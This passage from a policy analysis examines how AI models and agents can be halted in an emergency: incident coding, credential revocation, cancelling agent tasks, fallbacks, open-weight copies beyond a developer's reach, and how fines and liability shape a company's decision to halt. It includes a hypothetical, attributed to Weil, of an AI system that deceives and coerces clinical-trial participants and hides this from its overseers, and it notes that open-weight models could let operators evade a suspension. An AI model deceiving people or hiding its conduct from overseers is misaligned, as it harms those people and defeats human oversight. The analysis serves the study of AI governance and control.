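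The coding is more reliable on some questions than on others. The two models' codes matched in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on feasibility and in even fewer on how autonomous the system was. There is no agreement figure for the division between legal and technical gaps. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The finding that most systems kept running is much more reliable. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83 per cent involved no stop.

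The count of 506 legal gaps depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasoned that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down, with a remedy that works across borders. But he also accepts in his coding instructions that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, and a reader could fairly call that a technical gap.

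He used the rule to settle 78 disputed cases, and he reports the results with those cases decided the other way. But the rule had a wider influence, since it appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. The last two rows below apply a similar test to those 249.

| Treatment of the content cases | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 506 | 126 | 80% |
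| Count the 78 as available but unused stops | 428 | 126 | 77% |
| Count the 78 as technical gaps | 428 | 204 | 68% |
| Leave out the 249 | 257 | 126 | 67% |
| Count the 249 as technical gaps | 257 | 375 | 41% |

The last row reverses the main finding, but its rule is too strict, because a platform can delete a known deepfake with tools it already has. It is fairest to leave these cases out when considering suspension, since deleting a video doesn't suspend a service. Authority was missing in about two-thirds of the remaining cases, which fits the finding that few AI laws contain a binding power or duty to stop a system. The choice of rule hardly affects the result for agents, because only five agentic cases were legal gaps to begin with.

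### What a halt takes in practice

A developer that can switch off a model still has several jobs to do, and refusing new requests is the easiest. On the evening of the June order, Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, but at 9:59 the script received an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and directing users to Opus 4.8. By then more than four and a half hours had passed since the government's letter arrived, much longer than the ninety minutes Anthropic reportedly had. One user's log can't show when others lost access, but it suggests that even refusing new requests may take hours.

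A developer that wants to slow access or suspend a particular customer without shutting down the whole model needs its procedures ready. *Beyond Training* (2026) counts written procedures for these steps as part of a hosted model's off-switch.

#### Credentials

An AI agent usually holds two kinds of credential. The first gives its program access to the model, and the model's developer can revoke it. The second gives the program access to the customer's email, bank account or databases, and the developer normally has no control over it. A program that loses access to its model could therefore keep using those accounts with another developer's model.

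Revocation also has to cover any agents that the revoked agent has started. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. This works only if the services involved check whether a credential is still valid.

Deciding how completely to remove an agent is harder. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent may lose its current access but keep its registration and its trusted links to other systems, and so remain a dormant threat. However, deleting everything at once can destroy evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates the "suspended" and "retired" states to preserve audit records. An operator should suspend the agent first, and delete it only after copying the history that a victim may need as evidence.

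#### Work already under way

Cancelling an agent's current tasks may not stop them. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several widely used agent systems. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a standard for passing tasks between agents, has no command that cancels everything, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one. Someone must then check that the tasks have stopped.

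All of this requires knowing what the agent has started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with test environments, recommends recording every task that an agent begins or delegates, including those scheduled for later, together with the permissions it used. A shutdown program can then cancel only the related tasks. If the records are incomplete, it may have to interrupt unrelated work. For the forty accounts, good records could allow the program to cancel a few hundred harmful tasks without stopping every payment that the forty businesses had in progress.

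Reversing half-finished work is harder. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the operator needs saved checkpoints and a compensating action for each action already completed. A refund can compensate for a mistaken payment, but no action can restore the confidentiality of an email that a stranger has read. Perez suggests delaying when some actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Keeping files recoverable would have protected the firms whose records the agents deleted. Such delays would also slow ordinary business, so he would limit them to actions that could do serious harm.

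The system then has to stay stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, relying partly on air brakes to hold it. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and explosions killed 47 people. Nobody had made sure that the train would stay in place. Someone stopping an AI agent might make a similar mistake by overlooking a scheduled job that restarts it.

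### Falling back to something else

Reverting to an earlier model is the simplest way to keep customers' services running. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* describes a health research team at Ashoka University that had planned to test Fable 5 on medical questions and went back to Opus 4.8 after the withdrawal. The team had not yet built anything on Fable 5, so it lost its planned tests but no working service.

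A business that has built an application on an AI model usually has to change more than one setting to switch to another model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines what happened to open-source applications when AI companies retired the models those applications used. Only 6.5 per cent of the switches to a new model changed configuration alone, and only 4 per cent mentioned a set of tests for comparing the results. Some applications returned a default response when the model failed, so their owners did not notice the outage for weeks. Email warnings sometimes went to a contractor who had set up the account.

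Most owners given a year's notice moved in good time, but most of those given sixty days reacted late, and emergency repairs rose twenty-five-fold in the week after the shutdown. An emergency suspension may come with no notice at all, so its effects would probably be worse than those of the sixty-day retirements. Still, only 8 per cent of the affected applications left the provider. This is mildly reassuring for a developer that fears losing customers if it halts a model, though customers may be less forgiving of a sudden halt than of a planned retirement.

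A business can also turn to another developer. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing a substitute from a different provider for each use in advance and measuring how much quality the business would lose. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested automatic switching in the middle of conversations, which requires passing the earlier messages to the new model. The test ran a hundred conversations at once, and its repeated attempts overwhelmed one candidate's free service, which accepted only fifteen requests a minute. Paying customers get higher limits, but several thousand businesses switching on the same evening could face a similar problem. Two suppliers may also depend on the same infrastructure. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services (*Oops! ChatGPT is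 Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026).

The last fallback is for people to do the work manually. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a manual procedure that exists only on paper does not count as a safeguard. Staff must be available, still know how to do the work, and practise it often enough to stay competent. Keeping them ready costs money every month, and a business that adopted an agent to save on wages has a reason to cut that spending. Chandrakant Agrawal, a software executive, told NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* that a company may lose whole processes it has redesigned around AI, not just a feature.

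Perez would legally require essential services to maintain a minimum level of continuity. A hospital would have to be able to triage patients without AI, and a bank to authorise payments, though neither would have to match its normal service. He finds no such duty in existing continuity rules or AI laws. The case for one is strong, because a patient has no say in whether the hospital keeps a backup. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) goes further and treats dependence as a safety fault in itself, on the principle that nobody should deploy a system in a way that prevents its emergency shutdown.

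### Copies that the developer does not control

All of these steps depend on someone knowing where the model is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system that remains inside data centres as fairly straightforward. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers using large amounts of cloud computing arrange a direct way to contact the cloud provider, so that the provider can switch off the machines on request.

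Arrangements for suspending hosted AI services cannot stop a model that someone runs on their own server from published or stolen weights. An operator whose hosted model has gone offline could download an open model and connect its agent to that, with the same instructions and access to other systems.

This complicates continuity planning, because a model on the customer's own machines is also the best protection against a sudden withdrawal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises organisations with security-critical work to practise switching to open-weight models hosted in their own country, so that another withdrawal like the one in June would reduce their capability without removing it. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but the same preparation would make a suspension order much easier to evade for an operator whose agents are breaking into other firms' computers.

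## Whether fines and liability would make a company halt

A company with an order to halt and a working off-switch still has to decide whether to obey. If it considered only money, it would compare what it gains by running the service for another day with what it risks, and halt when

*r* + *c* < *h* × *s* × *L* + *f*

- *r* is the profit it keeps by running for another day.
- *c* is the liability to customers that it avoids by not halting.
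- *h* is the chance that the service causes serious harm that day.
- *L* is the loss if it does.
- *s* is the share of that loss that the company expects to pay in the end.
- *f* is the fine it expects for defying an order that day.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *r* is $45 million, *c* is $10 million, *h* is 1 per cent, *L* is $10 billion and *s* is 30 per cent. The expected harm is $100 million a day, but the company expects to pay only $30 million of it.

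| Situation | Gain from running on | Expected cost of running on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | $55 million | $30 million | Runs on |
| An order, with an expected fine of $20 million a day | $55 million | $50 million | Runs on |
| The same order, with a safe harbour against customers' claims | $45 million | $50 million | Halts |

The safe harbour changes the company's decision only because the fine has already brought the cost of continuing close to the cost of halting. Without an order, and so without a fine, a company protected from its customers' claims would still face a cost of $45 million for halting and $30 million for continuing, so it would keep the service running.

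Developers' standard terms already exclude most such claims, so *c* would mostly come from large customers that had negotiated a promise of uninterrupted service. A statutory safe harbour would make these customers bear their losses instead of the company, so it should cover only claims about the interruption. The company should remain liable for what its agents did before the halt, and for a careless shutdown that left payments half made.

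### How small errors change the decision

The next table shows results for different chances of harm and different shares paid by the company. Each amount is the company's expected cost of keeping the service running for a day, including the $20 million fine. The company halts if that cost is above $45 million with a safe harbour, or above $55 million without one.

| Chance of harm that day | Company pays 10% | Company pays 30% | Company pays 60% |
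|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million | $35 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| 2% | $40 million | $80 million | $140 million |

The safe harbour changes the decision in only two of the nine cases, where the cost is $50 million. In the original example, the company would keep the service running despite the safe harbour if it estimated its share at 24 per cent instead of 30, or the chance of harm at 0.8 per cent instead of 1. Nobody can estimate either figure that precisely, and managers who want to keep selling will tend to believe the lower estimates. The fine is uncertain as well. If the company sees an even chance of escaping the $20 million fine, the expected fine is $10 million, and the company would again keep the service running.

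A daily comparison also assumes that the company can restart as soon as the danger has passed. Suppose it needs two days to repair the fault but expects officials to take eighteen days to lift the order. With a safe harbour, obeying costs it eighteen days' profit, or $810 million. Defying the order costs two days of expected liability and eighteen days of fines, or $420 million, so the company would keep running. If officials would lift the order after two days, obeying would cost $90 million and defying it $100 million, so the company would obey. A clear rule for resuming service could therefore increase compliance as much as a larger fine.

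A company needs much less pressure to take narrower measures. If the forty harmful accounts in the earlier example create nine-tenths of the risk, blocking them loses the company $200,000 a day in revenue but saves it $27 million a day in expected liability, so it would block them without an order. A full halt might not be in the public interest. If customers would lose $80 million a day, of which the company owed them only $10 million, the halt would cost the company and its customers $125 million to avoid $100 million of expected harm.

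### Why a company pays only part of the loss

A share of 30 per cent is not especially low, because it would result if victims had a 60 per cent chance of winning and could recover half their losses.

The first obstacle to holding a company liable is proof. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even a victim who knows must usually show that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a victim who claims the developer tested too little must show that more testing would have prevented the harm. He adds that courts often relax such requirements when they would defeat a whole class of deserving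 claims.

A failure to halt should be easier to link to the damage than a failure to test. If the developer had cut off the forty accounts at noon, their agents could not have used its model to break into anything that afternoon. The victim would still need records showing which model the agents used. A developer can keep such records when the model runs on its servers, but not when others run the published weights themselves. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring this proof can therefore favor developers who publish their weights, which is the riskier way to release a model.

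Some losses are also hard to recover even with perfect proof, notably the cost of investigating an intrusion that damaged nothing. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could create a duty of care for such cases by borrowing from the federal computer-crime statute. He would also let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If changes like these raised the company's share from 30 to 60 per cent, its expected liability would be $60 million a day, enough to make it halt without a fine or a safe harbour.

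Liability caps weaken a company's incentive to halt. A statute can limit what a company owes to third parties, which a contract with its customers cannot do. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of US nuclear power producers and requires them to insure themselves up to the limit. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the Act as a model for AI, because a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. A capped company has little reason to prevent losses above the cap.

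### Losses larger than the company's assets

A company's assets also limit how much the threat of liability can deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses cases where a party could cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

In his model, a party can spend effort *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A strictly liable party that is indifferent to risk and has assets *y*, worth less than *L*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so it takes too little care. It may also take up activities that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. For example, an owner with only $100 million might run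 a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

Halting a service is a form of care, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose the expected harm of $100 million a day comes from a 0.02 per cent chance of a $500 billion loss. The victims again have a 60 per cent chance of winning, and half their losses, or $250 billion, are recoverable in law. But the company has only $100 billion in assets, so its expected liability is $12 million a day, compared with $30 million in the original example. Even with the fine and the safe harbour, halting would cost it $45 million and continuing $32 million, so it keeps the service running. The expected harm to the public is the same in both examples, but the company has less reason to prevent the larger disaster.

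Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, more care only makes an accident less likely, but under negligence, enough care removes the liability altogether. Ramakrishnan applies this to a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. A strictly liable developer loses everything in either disaster, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. A company that halts at the first credible warning has a similar defence, so its lawyers can make a stronger case to its managers for halting.

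The incentive to halt is weakest after a disaster. A company that owes more than it can pay loses little by risking further harm, and running the service may be its only chance of earning enough to survive. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI developer in financial distress might race ahead with more dangerous models. Such a developer might also refuse to switch off the model that caused the disaster.

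Shavell considers several remedies, each with a drawback. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the expected harm through its premiums, but the company may take less care if the insurer can't observe its precautions. A minimum asset requirement excludes companies that could afford the expected losses but not the worst case. Shavell returned to both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) and reached much the same view. Courts could also hold a parent company liable, which helps if the parent has money and controls what the subsidiary does. The other options are safety regulation and criminal liability, neither of which depends on how much the company can pay.

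### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI companies pay for the risk of uninsurable catastrophes before they happen. If an AI system causes harm that the company can pay for, and the way it failed suggests that it could easily have caused a catastrophe, Weil would have courts add punitive damages for that risk.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million.

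The same method could make it expensive to ignore a warning. Suppose the agents from the forty accounts do $10 million of damage the day after the developer learns about them, and a jury decides that running the model that day carried a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The punitive damages would be $100 million, more than the $55 million the developer gained by keeping the model running.

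#### Objections to the proposal

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes would be hard to prove in most AI cases. They are also reluctant to let punitive damages reach a high multiple of the compensation, and in his example the multiple is 200. He replies that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Recklessness would be easier to prove against a company that keeps a service running after an order to suspend it or a detailed warning, because the company knows about the danger and has chosen to accept it.

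The proposal also requires a jury to estimate the probability of a harm that never happened. In the clinical trial example, a jury that chose 0.4 per cent instead of 0.2 would double the award to $4 billion. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and must do so before a failure has revealed anything about the system. That is a fair reply, but a jury needs an exact figure, while a regulator deciding on a halt needs to know only whether the danger outweighs the harm a halt would do.

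Weil accepts that his method works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to give any warning. Suppose that only one dangerous day in ten leads to a harm the developer could pay for and a successful claim. The developer in the example above would then expect to pay $10 million per dangerous day, and the award would have to rise to $1 billion to make up for the days that lead to no award. A smaller company might be unable to pay that much.

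Companies might also prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agrees that this is a danger in an online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the proposal. He would give heavy weight to how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That would help, but a jury would have to estimate this too.

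Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer without affordable cover or enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. Such a rule could force a halt faster than a lawsuit, since an insurer that lost confidence in a model could withdraw its cover. But policies usually require notice before cancellation, so the model could keep running for days or weeks.

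Van der Merwe and colleagues would give liability a smaller role, as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. They have the better case on the narrow question of halting, because a regulator with the right powers can act during the danger, whereas a court rules years later. Expected damages can influence a company before any trial, as Weil argues, but the company has to guess how large they will be.

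### How large are the fines?

The hypothetical $20 million fine equals the daily maximum for defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That is about a tenth of a day's revenue for a developer with revenue of $70 billion a year, a plausible figure for one of the largest in late 2026.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Compared with revenue of $70 billion a year |
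|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, general rules | $2 million a day | About 1% of a day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | $20 million a day | About 10% of a day's revenue |
| EU AI Act, 3% of annual turnover | $2.1 billion | About eleven days' revenue |

A halt would cost the developer less than its total revenue, because the developer would save some computing costs and one model usually earns only part of that revenue. Suppose the suspended model brings in half of the $192 million a day, and $45 million of that is left after subtracting the costs a halt would save. The $20 million fine would then be 44 per cent of the developer's daily loss. The loss would be smaller if many customers switched to one of the developer's older models.

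A company's incentive to keep a model running depends on how much worse off a halt would make it, not on its overall profit. Even a developer that loses money every year has a reason to avoid a halt, because it would lose the model's revenue and still have to pay salaries, rent and debts from past training.

A flat maximum also puts more pressure on small companies than on large ones. The smallest company that the bill would cover, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes in about $1.4 million a day. The same $20 million is more than two weeks of its revenue, so it would refuse to halt only if it were desperate or very sure of its legal position. In the original example, the large company without a safe harbour would halt only if the expected fine exceeded $25 million a day. A maximum set as a share of revenue would press on both companies more evenly.

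The EU's penalty grows with revenue, but it is a single fine. A company certain of paying the full $2.1 billion would need thirty-eight days of gains at $55 million a day to cover it. Once the company had decided to pay, another day of refusal would add nothing to the penalty unless the Commission could impose a further fine. A daily fine would increase with each day of refusal. Damages modelled on CERCLA would also grow with the harm, because the company would owe up to three times the loss in addition to the loss itself. They could raise its expected liability from $30 million to $120 million a day, if it could pay.

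### What the sum leaves out

A company can weigh a fine against its profits, but criminal penalties can fall on the people who make the decision, and a chief executive can't offset a prison sentence with company profits. Shavell includes criminal liability among his remedies for this reason, although he notes that punishing people is expensive for society. Court orders have a similar advantage over ordinary fines, because a judge can hold a company that defies an injunction in contempt, raise the daily penalty until it obeys, and in serious cases jail those responsible.

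Ramakrishnan cites research in which lawsuits deterred companies more by harming their reputations than by making them pay damages. Concern for reputation can encourage a company to halt, since it may lose customers if it becomes known for defying safety orders. But it can also discourage a halt, because a company known for switching models off may lose the customers who most need a reliable service.

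Anthropic's compliance in June 2026 with an order it thought unjustified is the best real evidence. But the company risked penalties far heavier than $20 million a day if it refused, and obeying cost it fairly little because the models had only just gone on sale. Its compliance therefore shows little about whether a fine of $20 million a day would persuade a company to halt a model that thousands of businesses had relied on for a year.

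### Who pays for a mistaken order?

Officials also have to compare the cost of a halt with the harm it would avoid. Suppose a ten-day halt would cost the company and its customers $550 million in all. If the service has a 1 per cent chance each day of causing a $10 billion loss, the chance over ten days is about one in ten. The halt therefore avoids nearly $1 billion of expected harm, and the order is worth giving. But if it turns out to have been unnecessary, the officials will have stopped a valuable service without preventing any harm.

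An agency that pays no compensation has too little reason to hesitate. It could order a halt that costs other people $550 million to avoid $50 million of expected harm. Making the agency pay for its mistakes would discourage rash orders. US federal courts already apply this idea between private parties. Someone who wants a preliminary injunction normally has to provide security for the other side's losses in case the injunction proves wrong, though the federal government is exempt.

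Compensation would also deter needed orders, and how much it did so would depend largely on what counts as a mistake. In this example, the disaster has a one-in-ten chance of happening, so about nine halts in ten would look unnecessary afterwards. If the agency had to pay whenever the harm would not have occurred, it would expect to pay about $500 million for a reasonable order, and hardly any official would sign one. If it paid only when the evidence at the time did not justify the order, and courts found this in one case in twenty, it would expect to pay $27.5 million.

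A narrower test is therefore better, and the money should not come from the agency's own budget, because an official whose department could lose a year's funding will think about the department first. A separate fund could pay instead, as under CERCLA. Publishing an account of each payment would still embarrass an agency that kept making mistakes. Customers should also be able to claim from the fund, because a safe harbour would otherwise leave them unable to recover their losses from an order that should not have been issued.

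Like CERCLA's right to repayment, the fund would also make companies more willing to obey an order. It would pay nothing when the order was justified, so it would not replace the fine.

### Does liability discourage reporting?

A company can act on a risk only if it looks for it, and liability gives it some reason not to look. Ramakrishnan argues that test results and incident records help injured people prove what caused their loss, and can show that the company knew about the risk. That knowledge may expose the company to punitive damages. Good records can also help a company show that it was careful, but a self-interested company may decide it is safer not to look for risks.

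A company can expect to pay less by concealing harm than by reporting it. Suppose its agents have done $200 million of damage that nobody has yet traced to it. If the company reports the incident, it expects to pay 60 per cent of the damage, or $120 million. If it stays silent and has a one-in-four chance of discovery, it expects to pay a quarter of that, or $30 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the penalty for concealment, paid on discovery in addition to the $120 million, exceeded $360 million.

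OpenAI's experience shows that disclosing an incident can have legal consequences, but also that a company may disclose one anyway. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents about the incident, Axios reported, and California's later lawsuit relies partly on what OpenAI told investigators. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public when OpenAI disclosed it, so OpenAI might not have been able to stay silent for long. The Medicare incident is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to report, because the Australian government knew nothing about it until OpenAI wrote to it.

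Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Evidence of carelessness would matter less, but evidence of which model caused the harm would become more valuable to victims and more costly to the company. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for developers that fail to look for or disclose harm they have caused, or that don't employ independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and to let outsiders check that they do.

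Legislators could also limit how claimants use a report. Federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in damages suits, although claimants can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would stop claimants from using a developer's timely warning as an admission of fault, but still let them demand the logs of what its agents did. The rule should not protect a developer that sent the warning and then left the agents running.
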